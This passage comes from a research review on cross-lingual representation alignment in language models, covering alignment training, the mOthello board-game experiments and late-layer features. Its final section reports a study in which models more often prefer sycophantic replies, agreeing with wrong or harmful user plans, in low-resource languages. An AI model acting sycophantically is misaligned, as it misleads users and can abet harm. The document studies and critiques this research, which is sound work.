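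Training the model to match sentences considerably improved topic classification when the researchers trained only the final layer for the task. The gain disappeared when they trained the whole model, which reached 88% accuracy even without alignment training. In part-of-speech tagging, combining all three alignment goals slightly lowered accuracy when they trained only the final layer.

Matching tokens damaged the alignment of sentences. The proportion of Kazakh sentences with their English translation among the five closest sentences fell by 67 percentage points. The worse results that followed are what we would expect if closer alignment improves performance.

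Filling in hidden words is a better counterexample. It raised the same proportion by 4 points, compared with 6 for matching sentences, yet topic accuracy hardly changed. Two methods can therefore improve alignment by similar amounts but have very different effects on a task. Matching sentences may have helped because learning to tell sentences apart can make their vectors more informative in every language, even if the languages come no closer together.

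Veitsman and colleagues attribute the inconsistent effects to conflict between the alignment goals and the tasks. They compared the gradients from alignment training with those from task training and found that most of the cosine similarities were between −0.1 and 0.2, with generally higher values for the topic task than for the part-of-speech task. Values this close to 0 suggest that the two kinds of training mostly change the model in unrelated ways, which would explain a lack of benefit better than harm. The study covers only one small model and doesn't examine the effects of its original training data or tokenizer.

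### Alignment without transfer in a board game

An earlier experiment with an artificial task separated alignment from transfer more cleanly. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained small models to continue games of Othello, in which two players place pieces on a board of 64 squares. Each "language" had its own tokens for the same moves. To measure alignment, they trained a classifier to predict the state of the board from the model's vectors in one language, then tested it on games in another.

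When the two languages shared no tokens, the classifier correctly identified 53% of the squares in the second language. With two shared tokens, it identified 97%. Languages that split a move into several tokens needed four shared tokens to reach the same accuracy.

To test transfer, the team first trained models only on games that began with the same three moves, so that the models had something left to learn. The team then trained them further in one language on games with any opening. Performance improved in that language but fell in the other, even when the two languages were well aligned.

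The later layers could use the shared representation, so an inability to use it doesn't explain this. Using one language's classifier to edit the board represented inside a model that was processing the other language changed the predicted moves to fit the edited board. The average number of errors was 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the second language's own classifier and 2.68 without editing.

Training models from the start to predict moves in a common set of tokens, whatever the language of the game, made further training in one language improve the other as well. In the simplest case, the two improved equally. A likely explanation is that further training mainly changes how the model turns a board position into the tokens of one language. With a common output, that step is the same for both languages.

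Many tests of language models use the same set of answers in every language, whereas real languages use different words. In the experiments of Kallini and colleagues, where skills learned in English often carried over, the models chose from three labels that were the same in every language. Ravisankar and colleagues used the letters of multiple-choice options. By contrast, von Rad and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, which requires words in a particular language, and found no clear gain in transfer from closer alignment. Alignment may therefore help a model understand Swahili more than it helps the model write it.

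Similar vectors may be less usable in other models than they were in the Othello models. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, swapping the values of shared features between languages often changed the predicted next word.

### Where non-English answers go wrong

Harrasse and colleagues looked for the source of such failures in their five-language models. They trained one model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after, reasoning that the features that changed most had been inadequate. They counted a feature as strongly changed if the cosine similarity between its old and new versions was below 0.5.

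Most of the features that changed strongly were in the late layers, especially the last of the 12. These late-layer features became stronger and raised the probability of words in the language used for further training. In traced examples in Arabic, Chinese and German, activating groups of these features could improve the model's answers.

This and the weaker links they had found for fragmented words led them to conclude that the gaps between languages come more from fragmented input and weak late-layer features than from the lack of a shared space. If so, bringing Arabic closer to English in the middle layers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

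Comparing the model before and after training is not conclusive by itself. A model trained further on Arabic alone will learn to favour Arabic words, which will change the late layers whether or not those layers caused its earlier mistakes. Further training on English would give a baseline for how much change to expect. The experiments that activate features are stronger evidence, but middle layers can also cause mistakes, as with the missing "men and women" features for Arabic.

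The Italian results are compatible with this explanation. A model that answers with a letter doesn't have to produce Italian words, so weak late-layer features for Italian would do little harm. Its remaining mistakes are more likely to come from earlier layers.

### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

The same argument can apply to behaviour that a model learns in safety training, which is mostly in English. If a harmful request in Khmer produces much the same internal representation as its English translation, the model should respond to both in the same way. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied one such behaviour. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong or plans something harmful. (The "alignment" in their title refers to human preferences and safety, not to matching representations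 between languages.)

They suspected that high fertility weakens the effect of safety training. A concept split into many tokens may be harder for the model to recognise, so the model may not respond as it learned to in English.

Shah and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters on 150 prompts for each of 33 topics, from diets to illegal activities, in 38 languages. This gave about 1.1 million tests. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't. The researchers calculated the average log-probability per token of each reply and recorded which was higher. This method avoids judging a model's writing in languages it can barely write. Machine translation produced the non-English versions, and two people fluent in each language checked samples.

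The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply. The last group consists of Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the usual instruction-tuning data.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages almost absent from instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
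| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap between the first and last groups was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, fertility also correlated strongly and positively with sycophancy. The correlation did not hold in Gemma and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently. These models were hardly more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which is mostly Indian languages, than in the high-resource one.

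Shah and colleagues' design doesn't support their claim of causal evidence that safety training depends on vocabulary coverage. They correlated fertility with sycophancy without controlling for data share. A separate regression includes resource group, language family and script, but not fertility. The three resource groups are also too coarse to stand in for data share, since languages within a group can differ greatly in their amount of text. Sarvam-M is not a clearer test either, because it has both a tokenizer suited to Indian languages and more training in them.

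Another problem is that the study measures fertility by treating any text between spaces as a word. This inflates the figures for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and for Chinese, Japanese and Thai in the high-resource group.

It is also uncertain how much of the increase is sycophancy. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and the averages in the last column are between 35% and 57%, so some of the increase may come from models failing to understand the text. Random choice can't explain why several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But in the published examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's wording, which could lead a model that understands little of either reply to assign it a higher probability.

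The study doesn't measure how closely internal representations match across languages, so it can't show whether poor alignment connects fertility to sycophancy. Testing this would require giving the same safety training to models that differ only in their tokenizer, then comparing their internal representations and their answers.
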